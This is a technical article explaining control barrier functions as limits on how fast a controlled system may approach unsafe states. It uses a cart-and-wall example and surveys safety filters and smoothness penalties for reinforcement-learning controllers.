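# Control barrier function conditions as limits on the rate of approach to unsafe states

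## Safety margins, safe sets and a cart approaching a wall

A control barrier function is a function that engineers use to keep a controlled system, such as a car or a drone, out of unsafe states. It assigns each state of the system a number, the safety margin, which measures how much room remains before the state becomes unsafe. An accompanying condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys applications to cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking machines. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) adds an application to battery packs that must not overheat.

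The designer of a system that must avoid both erratic behaviour and harmful states has to decide which quantity to limit. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Limiting how fast its actions change therefore addresses sudden, jerky action, a visible sign of trouble, but does not ensure safety. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of safety device that does not intervene until the system reaches the boundary of its safe states, and then substitutes a fallback action. If the main controller keeps driving towards the boundary, the switching can produce chatter and erratic motion even though the system never becomes unsafe. Conversely, a cart rolling towards a wall at constant speed moves smoothly until it hits the wall.

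### States, actions and the cart

The *state* of a system, written x, is the set of variables that describe it at one moment. Wang and colleagues use five for a small car on a race track: two for its position and one each for its heading, speed and turn rate. The *action*, written u, is the input that the controller chooses. For the race car, it consists of a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration, and the forward acceleration must lie between −1 and 1 m/s². Every real system has such bounds because its motors and brakes have limited force, and the permitted actions are those within the bounds. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that picks an action for each state.

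The *dynamics* of a system determine how its state changes under a given action. Work on control barrier functions mostly writes them as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the dot stands for a rate of change in time. The term f(x) is the motion that the system would have with the action at zero, such as the coasting of a car. The factor g(x) converts the action into motion. Wang and colleagues call f the drift dynamics and g the control directions. "Drift" in this sense is a technical word for unforced motion, which may be harmless or may even carry the system away from danger.

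A cart on a straight track makes a good example, because its arithmetic fits on one line. Its state is a single number, the distance d in metres to a wall ahead. Its action u is the speed at which it approaches the wall, in metres per second, with negative values for backing away. The distance therefore shrinks at the rate u:

ḋ = −u.

In the general notation, f is 0 and g is −1. The cart starts at d = 10 m and has a top speed of 2 m/s, so at full speed it would hit the wall after 5 seconds. These figures and the calculations based on them are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

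Moon and colleagues simulate a closely similar set-up, in which an object moves along a line with a wall in its way. The action is the object's velocity, and the baseline controller heads for a point beyond the wall, so only a safety condition prevents a collision. They note that choosing velocity directly is unrealistic, because mechanical systems usually take forces or accelerations as commands and a controller cannot set their speed at will. This idealisation matters whenever braking matters, because the cart here can stop instantly from 2 m/s and no real cart can.

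### Margins and safe sets

The *safety margin* h(x) is a number that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the cart, the obvious choice is h = d, the distance to the wall. The margin can also measure quantities other than distance. For example, a battery pack with a temperature limit of 60 °C has a margin of 15 °C when it is at 45 °C.

Negative margins make more sense when the safety boundary lies some way in front of the hazard. If the boundary were the wall itself, a cart at d = −1 m would be inside the wall. Moon and colleagues place the wall at 1 m and the safety line at 3 m, so an object at 10 m has a margin of 7 m. An object at 2 m has a margin of −1 m, which means it has crossed the line but has not yet hit the wall. Negative margins are useful because a disturbance can push a system over the line, and its controller then needs a measure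 of how far the system has to come back.

When there are several hazards, the smallest individual margin can serve as the overall margin. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, do this for a robot in a plane that must stay at least 0.5 m from each of two points. The robot starts about 2.24 m from the nearer point and 3.91 m from the farther one, so its initial margin is about 1.74 m, and the farther point does not affect it at first.

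The *safe set* S is the collection of all states whose margin is not negative:

S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

For the cart it is every position with d ≥ 0. (The sign is a convention, and Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, note that many works reverse it.)

Building h directly from the rule the system has to obey works for the cart but often fails for heavier machines, because a state can break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but will whatever the driver does. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains only states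 from which the system can go on obeying the rules. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to violate nothing now can steer a system into a state where it can no longer avoid a catastrophe.

A margin h for the car has to account for speed as well as distance, so that h is already negative when the car is two feet away and traveling at 100 miles per hour. In Wang and colleagues' race track example, the largest possible safe set shrinks inward from the edges of the track as the car's speed rises, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. Distance alone works as a margin for the cart only because the cart can stop at once. From any d ≥ 0, the action u = 0 holds it in place, so the constraint set and the safe set are the same.

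What a designer wants from a safe set is that the system stays in it. *Forward invariance* is the property that a system starting in a set never leaves it:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the system together with its controller and has no meaning for the system alone. Consider two policies for the cart, with the same track, wall and set d ≥ 0. Under the first, the cart drives at 2 m/s whatever the distance and leaves the set after 5 seconds. Under the second, it drives at 2 m/s while it is more than 1 m from the wall and stands still otherwise. It therefore stops after 4.5 seconds, 1 m from the wall, and the set is forward invariant.

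### The speed of approach

Knowing that the margin is positive now does not settle whether it will stay positive, and Singletary and colleagues say as much: checking the sign of h is not enough to ensure safety. A cart 0.1 m from the wall has a margin of 0.1 m whether it is parked there or moving at 2 m/s, and in the second case it has a twentieth of a second left. The missing piece of information is how fast the margin is changing. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) gives the standard expression for this rate:

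ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u).

The bracket is ẋ, the rate at which each state variable changes. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the margin h rises as each variable increases. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives ḣ, the rate of change of h. A negative value means the system is approaching the boundary, so −ḣ is the speed of approach in units of h per second, which are metres per second for the cart and degrees per second for the battery. For the cart, the gradient is 1 and the expression reduces to ḣ = −u, which is −2 m/s at full speed towards the wall.

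A robot in the plane can move in many directions, whereas motion on a line allows only two. In the example from Singletary and colleagues, the robot starts at (0, 0), the nearer obstacle is at (1, 2), and the action is the robot's velocity. If the robot moves at 1 m/s, ḣ is −1 m/s when it heads straight for the obstacle and +1 m/s when it heads straight away. If it moves at right angles to the direction of the obstacle, ḣ is initially zero. The goal is at (3, 5), almost directly behind the obstacle, so heading for it gives ḣ = −0.997 m/s. At this speed, ḣ can therefore take any value from −1 to +1 m/s, depending on the direction. Doubling the speed doubles ḣ in each case.

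The speed of approach depends on the state and on the size and direction of the present action. The formula does not include u̇, the rate of change of the action. A cart 4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s may have held that speed since it set off, or it may have stood still until a moment ago and then jumped to full speed. The action changed much more abruptly in the second case, but ḣ is −2 m/s in both, and either cart will reach the wall in two seconds if nothing changes.

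ḣ also depends on f, so a small or unchanging action does not guarantee a small ḣ. The cart example doesn't show this because its f is zero. If the cart is instead on a conveyor belt that runs towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, and u is its speed relative to the belt, then ḋ = −0.5 − u. When the action u is zero, the margin still shrinks by half a metre every second, and the cart has to back up at 0.5 m/s relative to the belt to hold its position.

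The rate ḣ depends on the designer's choice of h as well as on the cart's motion, so a bound on ḣ means little unless h is specified. A designer who wants a margin that runs from 0 to 1 might define h = d/(1 + d), which gives the same safe states as h = d for positions in front of the wall. The rate is then −u/(1 + d)². For a cart moving at 2 m/s, this is about −0.017 per second at 10 m from the wall and −0.5 per second at 1 m. A limit such as "ḣ no lower than −0.1" would therefore force the cart to slow down at 1 m but not at 10 m.

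### Three quantities for a designer to limit

For the cart there are three candidates: the distance d, its rate of change ḋ, and the rate u̇ at which the action changes.

A limit on the distance d is the goal itself: d ≥ 0, or d ≥ 1 m if the designer wants a buffer. It does not specify what the controller should do at 6 m, and at the boundary the only option left is an abrupt stop. A limit on ḋ restricts how fast the cart may approach the wall. According to Garg and colleagues, this is the key idea of control barrier functions, which restrict the margin's rate of change using a function of the margin itself. The resulting inequality is the barrier condition. A limit on u̇ restricts the cart's acceleration. Going from 0 to 2 m/s in a tenth of a second requires an average acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity, while the same change over four seconds requires 0.5 m/s². Limiting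 u̇, the action rate, makes the ride smooth for a passenger, but the limit does not depend on where the wall is.

Engineers also limit the size of the action, which in the cart example is easy to confuse with ḋ because the two differ only in sign. On the conveyor belt they also differ in magnitude, since a cart that drives at its top speed of 2 m/s relative to the belt approaches the wall at 2.5 m/s. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists separate lower and upper bounds for the state, the action and the change in the action. The list does not include ḣ, which is not an independent variable because the state and action together determine it. A limit on ḣ works by ruling out different actions in different states.

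Smoothness has one more common measure, which concerns the policy and makes no direct reference to time. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in its input. For a policy π this reads

|π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ L |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of states. The policy u = 0.2d, for example, gives 2 m/s at 10 m and 1.8 m/s at 9 m, so its L is 0.2 per second. The policy that stops the cart abruptly at 1 m has no such constant. Its action differs by 2 m/s between two positions a millimetre either side of the stopping point, which would require an L of at least 1,000 per second, and positions closer together would require more still.

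Lipschitz conditions serve two different purposes in this literature. Ames and colleagues assume that the system and its controller together are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each state, the rate of motion changes by at most some finite constant L times the change in state. This ensures that each starting state leads to exactly one course of motion, and any finite L is enough, whether 0.2 or 1,000. A designer who fixes a small L in advance, to keep a policy from reacting sharply to small changes in state, imposes a much stronger requirement.

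## The barrier condition as a limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The barrier condition limits the speed of approach everywhere, not only at the boundary, and the limit tightens as the margin falls. It has this form because of shortcomings in two earlier conditions. Both guarantee safety, but one gives a controller too little guidance and the other gives it too little freedom.

### Nagumo's theorem

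A margin that changes continuously cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. To rule out an exit from the safe set, it is therefore enough to look at the states where h = 0 and check that the margin is not falling there. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo turned this idea into a theorem in the 1940s. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues state it for a system ẋ = f(x), where f already includes the effect of the policy:

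S is forward invariant if and only if ḣ(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0.

The motion must be locally Lipschitz, and the gradient of h must be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Other mathematicians independently rediscovered the result, including Bony and Brezis around the 1970s.

For the cart, the theorem requires u ≤ 0 at d = 0. It places no explicit limit on the cart's speed a millimetre from the wall. A policy of driving at 2 m/s until d = 0 and stopping there meets this requirement, but its action jumps at the boundary, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) discusses an existing method, invariance control, that imposes its conditions only on the boundary. Its control law is discontinuous and may chatter as a result.

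### From no approach to limited approach

In the 2000s, researchers used *barrier certificates* to prove the safety of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function B that is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. A system that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Setting B = −h turns the requirement that B never increase into ḣ ≥ 0, now imposed throughout the safe set. The first definition to use the name "control barrier function" extended this condition to systems with a controller by requiring that, in every state, some action give ḣ(x, u) ≥ 0.

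This condition is safe but very restrictive. For the cart it means u ≤ 0 at every distance, so a cart that starts 10 m from the wall may stand still or back away but may never approach. If it backs away to 12 m, it cannot return to 11 m. Ames and co-authors object in their 2016 paper and 2019 survey that the condition is stronger than safety requires, because it keeps the system inside every smaller set {x : h(x) ≥ c} that it enters, as well as the safe set.

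An obvious way to relax the condition is to allow some approach but cap its speed at a constant c:

ḣ ≥ −c.

A constant cap c on how fast the margin may shrink fails for every positive c. If the margin shrinks at the full rate c, it equals h(0) − ct and reaches zero after h(0)/c seconds. With c = 0.5 m/s, the cart can start 10 m from the wall, drive at a steady 0.5 m/s, and hit it after 20 seconds without exceeding the cap. Lowering the cap to 0.01 m/s only delays the collision to 1,000 seconds. The only safe constant is c = 0, which is the barrier certificate's condition.

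The limit therefore has to depend on the margin. The *barrier condition* is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a *class-K function*: a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Because α increases, a larger margin permits a faster approach. Because α(0) = 0, the limit on the boundary is ḣ ≥ 0, exactly as in Nagumo's theorem. The simplest choice is the linear one, α(h) = γh, where the *gain* γ is a positive constant in units of one over time. With γ = 0.2 per second, the cart may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 10 m away, 1 m/s at 5 m and 0.2 m/s at 1 m.

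A margin h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is some α for which at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition in every relevant state. Limits on the permitted actions can prevent a margin from being a CBF, as the cart on the conveyor belt shows. If the belt carries the cart towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, the condition with γ = 0.2 becomes u ≤ 0.2d − 0.5, so the cart must not drive forward on the belt at 2.5 m and must reverse when it is any closer. It can do this because its top speed is 2 m/s in either direction. If the belt runs at 3 m/s, the cart moves towards the wall at 1 m/s even when reversing at top speed. No permitted action then gives ḣ ≥ 0 at the boundary, so h = d is not a CBF for that system for any choice of α.

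The condition can also apply to states outside the safe set. An *extended* class-K function is also defined for negative margins, where its values are negative, so the condition there requires a positive ḣ. If the cart is 1 m past a safety line in front of the wall, then with γ = 0.2 it must retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. A controller that satisfies the extended condition therefore drives a system back toward the safe set after a disturbance pushes it out, as Ames and colleagues point out in the 2019 survey.

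Before the modern condition, viability theory, which studies sets within which a controlled system can remain, had already produced the inequality ḣ ≥ −h throughout the safe set. This is the linear case with γ = 1. The first version of the modern CBF used a *reciprocal* barrier function B, such as 1/h, which grows without limit as the system nears the boundary. In 2016, Ames and colleagues allowed such a function to grow according to Ḃ ≤ γ/B, which for B = 1/h is the same as ḣ ≥ −γh³, a non-linear case of the barrier condition. They also introduced the version that uses h directly, partly because unbounded values are awkward for the computers inside real machines. A reciprocal function also has no meaning once the system has left the safe set.

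### The velocity damper of the 1980s

Robot planners used a limit of this kind well before the term "control barrier function" existed. Faverjon and Tournassoud (1987), in *The Mixed Approach for Motion Planning*, combined a coarse global map with a local planner that could move close to obstacles. In other work from the same year they proposed treating obstacles as constraints on a robot's motion. Lahouar, Zeghloul and Romdhane, in *Collision Free Path Planning for Multi-DoF Manipulators*, give their constraint as

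ḋ ≥ −ξ (d − dₛ)/(dᵢ − dₛ) whenever d ≤ dᵢ.

Here d is the smallest distance between the robot and an object, and dₛ is the security distance the robot must keep. The planner ignores objects beyond the influence distance dᵢ, and the positive constant ξ sets how fast the robot may approach an object. Roboticists call this constraint a *velocity damper*.

Taking h = d − dₛ as the margin shows how it relates to the barrier condition. Since dₛ is constant, ḣ equals ḋ, and the constraint becomes

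ḣ ≥ −γh, with γ = ξ/(dᵢ − dₛ).

The velocity damper is therefore the linear barrier condition within the influence distance. For the cart, dₛ = 0, dᵢ = 10 m and ξ = 2 m/s give γ = 0.2 per second. Lahouar and colleagues note that a robot obeying the constraint approaches the security distance exponentially and never passes it. They extend the constraint to two separately controlled robots by allowing each robot half of the permitted approach speed, so that together they satisfy the constraint on the distance between them.

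The match is only partial, because the damper imposes no limit beyond dᵢ. With dᵢ = 5 m and ξ = 1 m/s, the gain is still 0.2 per second, but a cart arriving at 2 m/s would have to halve its speed the instant it came within 5 m. The barrier condition applies at every distance, so it has no such threshold. The damper is also defined only for distances, and CBF theory adds results on when a suitable α exists.

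Both forms remain in use. *NEO* (2020), a method for controlling robot arms, uses velocity dampers to avoid obstacles and keep joints within their limits. *ReMoSPLAT* (2025) applies them to a robot arm on a mobile base. *Robust Task-Space Quadratic Programming for Kinematic-Controlled Robots* (2023) starts from barrier function theory instead, but defines h as distance minus minimum distance, which is the margin implicit in the damper.

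### Why the condition keeps the cart safe

For the linear choice α(h) = γh, the proof of safety is short. Suppose that a system satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh at all times. Compare its margin with a number w that starts at the same value and shrinks exactly as fast as the condition permits:

ẇ = −γw, w(0) = h(0).

The solution is w(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). To show that h never falls below w, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate the product:

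d/dt [e^(γt) h(t)] = e^(γt) (ḣ(t) + γh(t)) ≥ 0.

The bracket on the right cannot be negative, because that is what the barrier condition says once γh has moved to the left-hand side. The product therefore never decreases, and it is always at least as large as its initial value h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

If h(0) is positive, the decaying exponential on the right-hand side is positive at every finite time, so the margin never reaches zero. A constant cap does not give this guarantee, because the comparison number then satisfies ẇ = −c and falls along a straight line that crosses zero.

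For a general class-K function α, Ames and colleagues used Nagumo's theorem in 2016 to argue that the set is forward invariant, because the barrier condition gives ḣ ≥ −α(0) = 0 where h = 0. This argument needs the assumption about the gradient of h on the boundary, which the 2016 paper did not state and the 2019 survey added. The proof for the linear case doesn't use the assumption, but it matters for some non-linear choices of α.

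If γ = 0.2 per second and the cart starts 10 m from the wall, it must still be at least 3.68 m away after 5 seconds, when an unrestricted cart at top speed would hit the wall. After 20 seconds, it must be at least 0.18 m away. A cart that approaches more slowly than the condition allows will be further away at both times.

Suppose, for example, that the cart would like to travel at 0.5 m/s throughout. At 10 m the condition allows 2 m/s, so it has no effect. The limit 0.2d falls to 0.5 m/s when d = 2.5 m, which the cart reaches after 15 seconds. From then on it must slow down, and if it always drives as fast as the condition allows, its distance is

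d(t) = 2.5e^(−0.2(t − 15)).

The table compares it with a cart that obeys only the constant cap of 0.5 m/s.

| Time | Distance under the constant cap | Distance under the barrier condition | Speed under the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 10 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 10 s | 5 m | 5 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 15 s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 20 s | 0 m (collision) | 0.92 m | 0.18 m/s |
| 25 s | – | 0.34 m | 0.07 m/s |
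| 30 s | – | 0.12 m | 0.02 m/s |

The two carts move identically for the first 15 seconds. The barrier condition does not slow the second cart over the first three quarters of the track, and then limits its speed in proportion to the remaining distance.

### Whether every safe system obeys a barrier condition

The proof above shows that the barrier condition is sufficient for safety. In 2016, Ames and colleagues proved that for many systems it is also necessary, so unlike ḣ ≥ 0, it does not exclude those that are safe. Suppose that the safe set S is nonempty and *compact* (for sets of this kind, closed and bounded), that h is continuously differentiable, and that the motion is locally Lipschitz. If S is forward invariant, then some class-K function α satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) throughout S. The 2019 survey gives a version for systems with a controller, which also assumes that the gradient of h is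 nonzero on the boundary. Under these assumptions, if some policy makes S forward invariant, then h is a CBF on S.

The proof constructs α from a function α₀, where α₀(r) is the fastest rate at which the margin shrinks among all states with a margin between 0 and r. This maximum is finite because the set of those states is compact. Raising r adds states, so α₀ never decreases. At r = 0 only boundary states remain, and by Nagumo's theorem the margin isn't shrinking in any of them, so α₀(0) is at most zero. Any class-K function that lies on or above α₀ can serve as α.

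Because of this result, the 2019 survey describes the barrier condition as minimally restrictive. That is true when α is free to vary, but a designer normally fixes α in advance, and then the condition can exclude safe policies. The earlier policy of driving the cart at 2 m/s until it is 1 m from the wall and then stopping illustrates this, although its abrupt stop puts it outside the theorem's assumptions. It satisfies the linear condition with γ = 2 per second, since the limit 2d is at least 2 m/s at every distance beyond 1 m. With γ = 0.2, the same policy is just as safe but breaks the condition as soon as the cart has moved, because the limit is then below 2 m/s.

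Without compactness, the converse can fail. Ames and colleagues give a system with two state variables and no controller:

ẋ₁ = −½x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁³ + 1, with h = x₂ − x₁².

The safe set is the unbounded region on and above a parabola, and the margin h changes at the rate ḣ = x₁h + 1. On the boundary h is zero, so ḣ = 1 and the system moves inwards, which makes the set forward invariant. Inside the set, however, the speed of approach at a given margin has no upper limit. Where h = 0.1, for instance, ḣ is 0 at x₁ = −10, −9 at x₁ = −100 and −99 at x₁ = −1,000. A class-K function has only one value at 0.1, and no finite value is large enough for every state with that margin, so h satisfies no barrier condition on the set even though the set is safe.

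The fault in such a case may lie with the margin and not with the set. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, study the system

ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u,

with the safe set x ≥ 0. The natural margin h = x fails for the same reason as before: at any fixed positive x, a sufficiently negative y makes ḣ = xy + 1 as negative as one likes. The margin e^y·x describes exactly the same safe set, because e^y is always positive. With u = 0, its rate of change is e^y, which is never negative, so it satisfies the barrier condition for every choice of α.

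Mestres and Cortés also prove that a CBF exists for several classes of unbounded safe set. In one class, some safe policy keeps each path that starts inside the set above a positive margin for ever, though the margin may differ between paths. With a broader definition of α, they show that every safe set has a suitable function. The question is harder under the standard definitions, and *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that some safe systems have no barrier function with the properties that earlier work assumed. But if the safe set is bounded and has a regular boundary, any margin that describes it correctly will work.

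### The quadratic-program safety filter

A controller designed to do a job, such as bringing the cart to a loading point, may propose actions that violate the barrier condition. A *safety filter* is a component that changes a proposed action as little as needed to satisfy a safety condition. If k(x) is the proposed action, the filter in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues chooses the action u that solves

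minimise ½|u − k(x)|²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The upper line measures how far the filter departs from the proposal, and the lower line is the barrier condition written out in full. Once the state is known, f, g, h and the gradient are numbers, so the constraint is linear in u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and computers can solve small ones quickly. In 2016, Ames and colleagues reported that controllers built around quadratic programs had run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

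With a single barrier condition and no bounds on the action, the solution has a formula. Let a = ∇h · g, which measures how strongly each component of the action raises the margin, and let

s = ∇h · (f + gk) + α(h),

the slack that the proposed action leaves in the condition. If s is zero or positive, the proposal already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it on unchanged. If s is negative, the filter applies the smallest correction that brings the slack back to zero:

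u = k − s a/|a|².

For the cart, f = 0 and a = −1, so s = γd − k. When the desired speed k exceeds γd, the formula gives u = k + (γd − k) = γd. Both cases fit into one line:

u = min(desired speed, γd).

The cart in the table followed this rule, moving at 0.5 m/s until d fell to 2.5 m and at 0.2d after that. The filter never speeds the cart up, and it leaves any proposal to stop or reverse unchanged.

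In more than one dimension, the filter can reduce one part of an action and leave another unchanged. The robot in the plane starts with a margin of 1.74 m. If it headed at 1 m/s for the goal behind the nearer obstacle, the margin would shrink at 0.997 m/s, but with γ = 0.2 per second the condition allows only 0.347 m/s. The filter reduces the component of velocity towards the obstacle to that rate and keeps the small sideways component of 0.077 m/s. The robot slows to about 0.36 m/s and its heading turns slightly away from the obstacle.

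Bounds on the action enter the quadratic program as further linear constraints. The program then has a solution in a given state only if some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition there, and the definition of a CBF requires such an action to exist in every relevant state. With the belt running at 3 m/s, the program would have no solution for a cart near the wall. Task requirements can conflict with safety in the same way. In *NEO*, the optimiser fails if the arm must follow its path exactly while an obstacle blocks that path, since no motion satisfies both constraints.

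Ames and their co-authors avoid this kind of conflict in the 2016 paper by making the barrier condition a hard constraint in their program and adding a variable that lets the controller fall short of the task, with a penalty for doing so. They apply the program to adaptive cruise control, where a driver may set a cruising speed higher than that of the car ahead. The controller holds the set speed when it can do so at a safe distance, and otherwise slows down to keep that distance.

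The safety guarantee also requires the resulting policy to be Lipschitz, and a CBF alone does not ensure this. Mestres and Cortés construct a system in which every state has an action that satisfies the condition, but no continuous policy does. On the boundary of its safe set, the actions that satisfy the condition form two separate bands, one available where a state variable x is at most 2 and the other where x is at least 1. Any policy that satisfies the condition on the whole boundary must jump between the bands somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2. The example depends on the action entering the dynamics non-linearly. For systems of the form f(x) + g(x)u with a compact safe set, a Lipschitz policy does exist if at every point on the boundary some action satisfies the condition with strict inequality. One such policy picks the smallest action that meets the condition in each state, which is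 what the filter does when the proposed action is zero.

*Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) calls a linear α the standard choice in filters of this type for robot arms that take velocity commands, and uses a quadratic program to find the allowed command nearest to the proposed one. The motors do not follow a commanded velocity instantly, so the guarantee holds on the real arm only if a lower-level controller reduces the tracking error exponentially fast, and only for a somewhat smaller safe set that leaves room for that error.

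## Limits on how fast actions change, and why they permit smooth drift

The barrier condition limits how fast a system may approach unsafe states, but it lets a controller jump between any two actions that satisfy it. Engineers have other reasons to forbid such jumps. Most of the recent work on preventing them concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

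### Oscillation, wear and failed transfer to hardware

Policies that learn in this way tend to oscillate, even on simple tasks. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) uses a task about as simple as the cart's. The policy receives the gap between a number and its target and outputs a correction, which should ideally equal the gap. The learned policies behaved more like a switch, applying a strong correction one way or the other, so they kept oscillating around the target. The task had no noise or complicated dynamics that could explain this.

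The oscillation is harmful on real machines. Neuroflight, an earlier neural-network controller for a quadrotor drone, followed a pilot's commands well in simulation, but on the drone its motor signals oscillated at high frequency, which could overheat the motors or make the drone impossible to fly. Mysore and colleagues report that only a handful of the Neuroflight controllers were fit to fly and that most transferred poorly from simulation to hardware.

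*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) traces the oscillation to policies that overreact to tiny changes in the state. It warns that the oscillation can wear components and, in severe cases, cause safety problems. Smoothness therefore has some effect on safety, since a drone with burnt-out motors is a hazard. But the two are different goals, and *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) lists them separately among the things that learned robot controllers lack.

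Passing a trained policy's output through a smoothing filter, as engineers do with older kinds of controller, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on their simple task, two filters caused some overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Their explanation is that the network learned to control the system without a filter, and adding one changes how the system responds. Later methods therefore mostly build smoothness into the policy or its training.

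### Four ways to require smoothness

An *action-rate limit* is a hard bound on how fast the action may change over time:

|u̇| ≤ r.

For the cart, r is a limit on acceleration. A digital controller picks a new action at regular intervals, so the limit applies to the change in action at each step. With r = 0.5 m/s² and ten steps a second, the cart may change its speed by at most 0.05 m/s per step.

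A network can satisfy such a limit by construction. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) describes a design in which, to raise an action, the network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 and the controller multiplies it by the largest increase available. That increase is the smaller of the limit per step and the room left below the actuator's maximum. A cart moving at 1.98 m/s with a top speed of 2 m/s could therefore add less than 0.02 m/s. The proof covers each actuator separately and shows that both limits hold with probability 1, regardless of how well the network has learned.

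*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) enforces the same limit less strictly. It sets a threshold for the difference between successive actions and adds a penalty to the training objective. The weight of the penalty rises while the difference exceeds the threshold and falls while it stays below. This encourages the policy to stay within the limit, but the weight rises only after violations occur.

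A *Lipschitz policy* with a small constant L is smooth over states instead of over time. If the state itself moves at a bounded speed, a bound over time follows, because

|u̇| ≤ L |ẋ|.

The policy u = 0.2d has L = 0.2 per second, so a cart that never exceeds 2 m/s changes speed at no more than 0.4 m/s². A policy can also obey an action-rate limit without having a finite L. Within 4 m of the wall, the policy u = √d brakes at a constant 0.5 m/s², but the slope of √d grows without bound as d approaches zero.

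A single small L for all states can prevent a policy from completing its task, since many tasks need a sharp change of action somewhere. Kobayashi therefore lets L vary by region, small where the policy should be steady and large where a slight change in state calls for a different action. A hard limit in each region would be ideal, but computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. Kobayashi instead samples states from a small box around the current one, averages how much the policy changes relative to the distance from the current state, and adds that average as a penalty to the training objective.

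The method that Mysore and colleagues published in 2020, *Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness* or CAPS, penalises differences between successive actions. Training maximises

J − λ₁ |π(xₜ) − π(xₜ₊₁)| − λ₂ |π(xₜ) − π(x̄)|,

where J is the usual measure of reward, xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are successive states, and x̄ is a random state close to xₜ. The two weights set how much reward the policy should give up for smoothness over time and for smoothness over nearby states.

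On the drone, training with CAPS reduced the average current from 22.87 amps with the best Neuroflight controller to 4.86, and reduced a measure of high-frequency content in the motor signals by 96 per cent. All the controllers trained with CAPS were fit to fly. They followed the pilot's commands less closely, with a mean error of 9.28 degrees per second against 5.19, but Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight.

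CAPS has a drawback that two short sequences of cart speeds illustrate. In the first, the speed goes 1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.2 m/s, and in the second it goes 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 m/s. One is a zigzag and the other a steady acceleration, but every step changes the speed by 0.2 m/s, so the CAPS penalty over time is the same for both. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise changes of the differences instead:

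|(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) − (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)|.

This penalty, called Grad-CAPS, is 0.4 m/s for each turn of the zigzag and zero for the steady acceleration. They also divide the penalty by the net change in action over the two steps. The net change is close to zero in a zigzag, so dividing by it penalizes zigzags more heavily. The division also makes the penalty less dependent on the units of the action.

The change matters on tasks that require quick reactions. In a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the policy without a penalty earned an average reward of 13,060, compared with 10,126 for CAPS and 13,092 for Grad-CAPS. The actions of Grad-CAPS fluctuated more than those of CAPS but less than those of the policy without a penalty. Lee and colleagues describe CAPS as favouring slow change and Grad-CAPS as favouring stable change.

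### Two studies from 2026

Kwak and Hwang address a weakness of CAPS, which is that it compares the policy's action with its action in artificial states that may never occur. Their method, ASAP, treats states as similar if they could have followed the same previous state. An extra network output learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and training penalises the policy for deviating from this prediction. If small random disturbances lead to slightly different next states, the prediction settles near the average action, and the penalty pulls the actions in all those states towards that average. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS penalty.

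On six standard simulated tasks, ASAP reduced the average smoothness score, for which lower is better, by 43.3 per cent with one learning algorithm and 27.9 per cent with another, and rewards mostly held up. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, ASAP reduced the score by 31.3 per cent and the mean position error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

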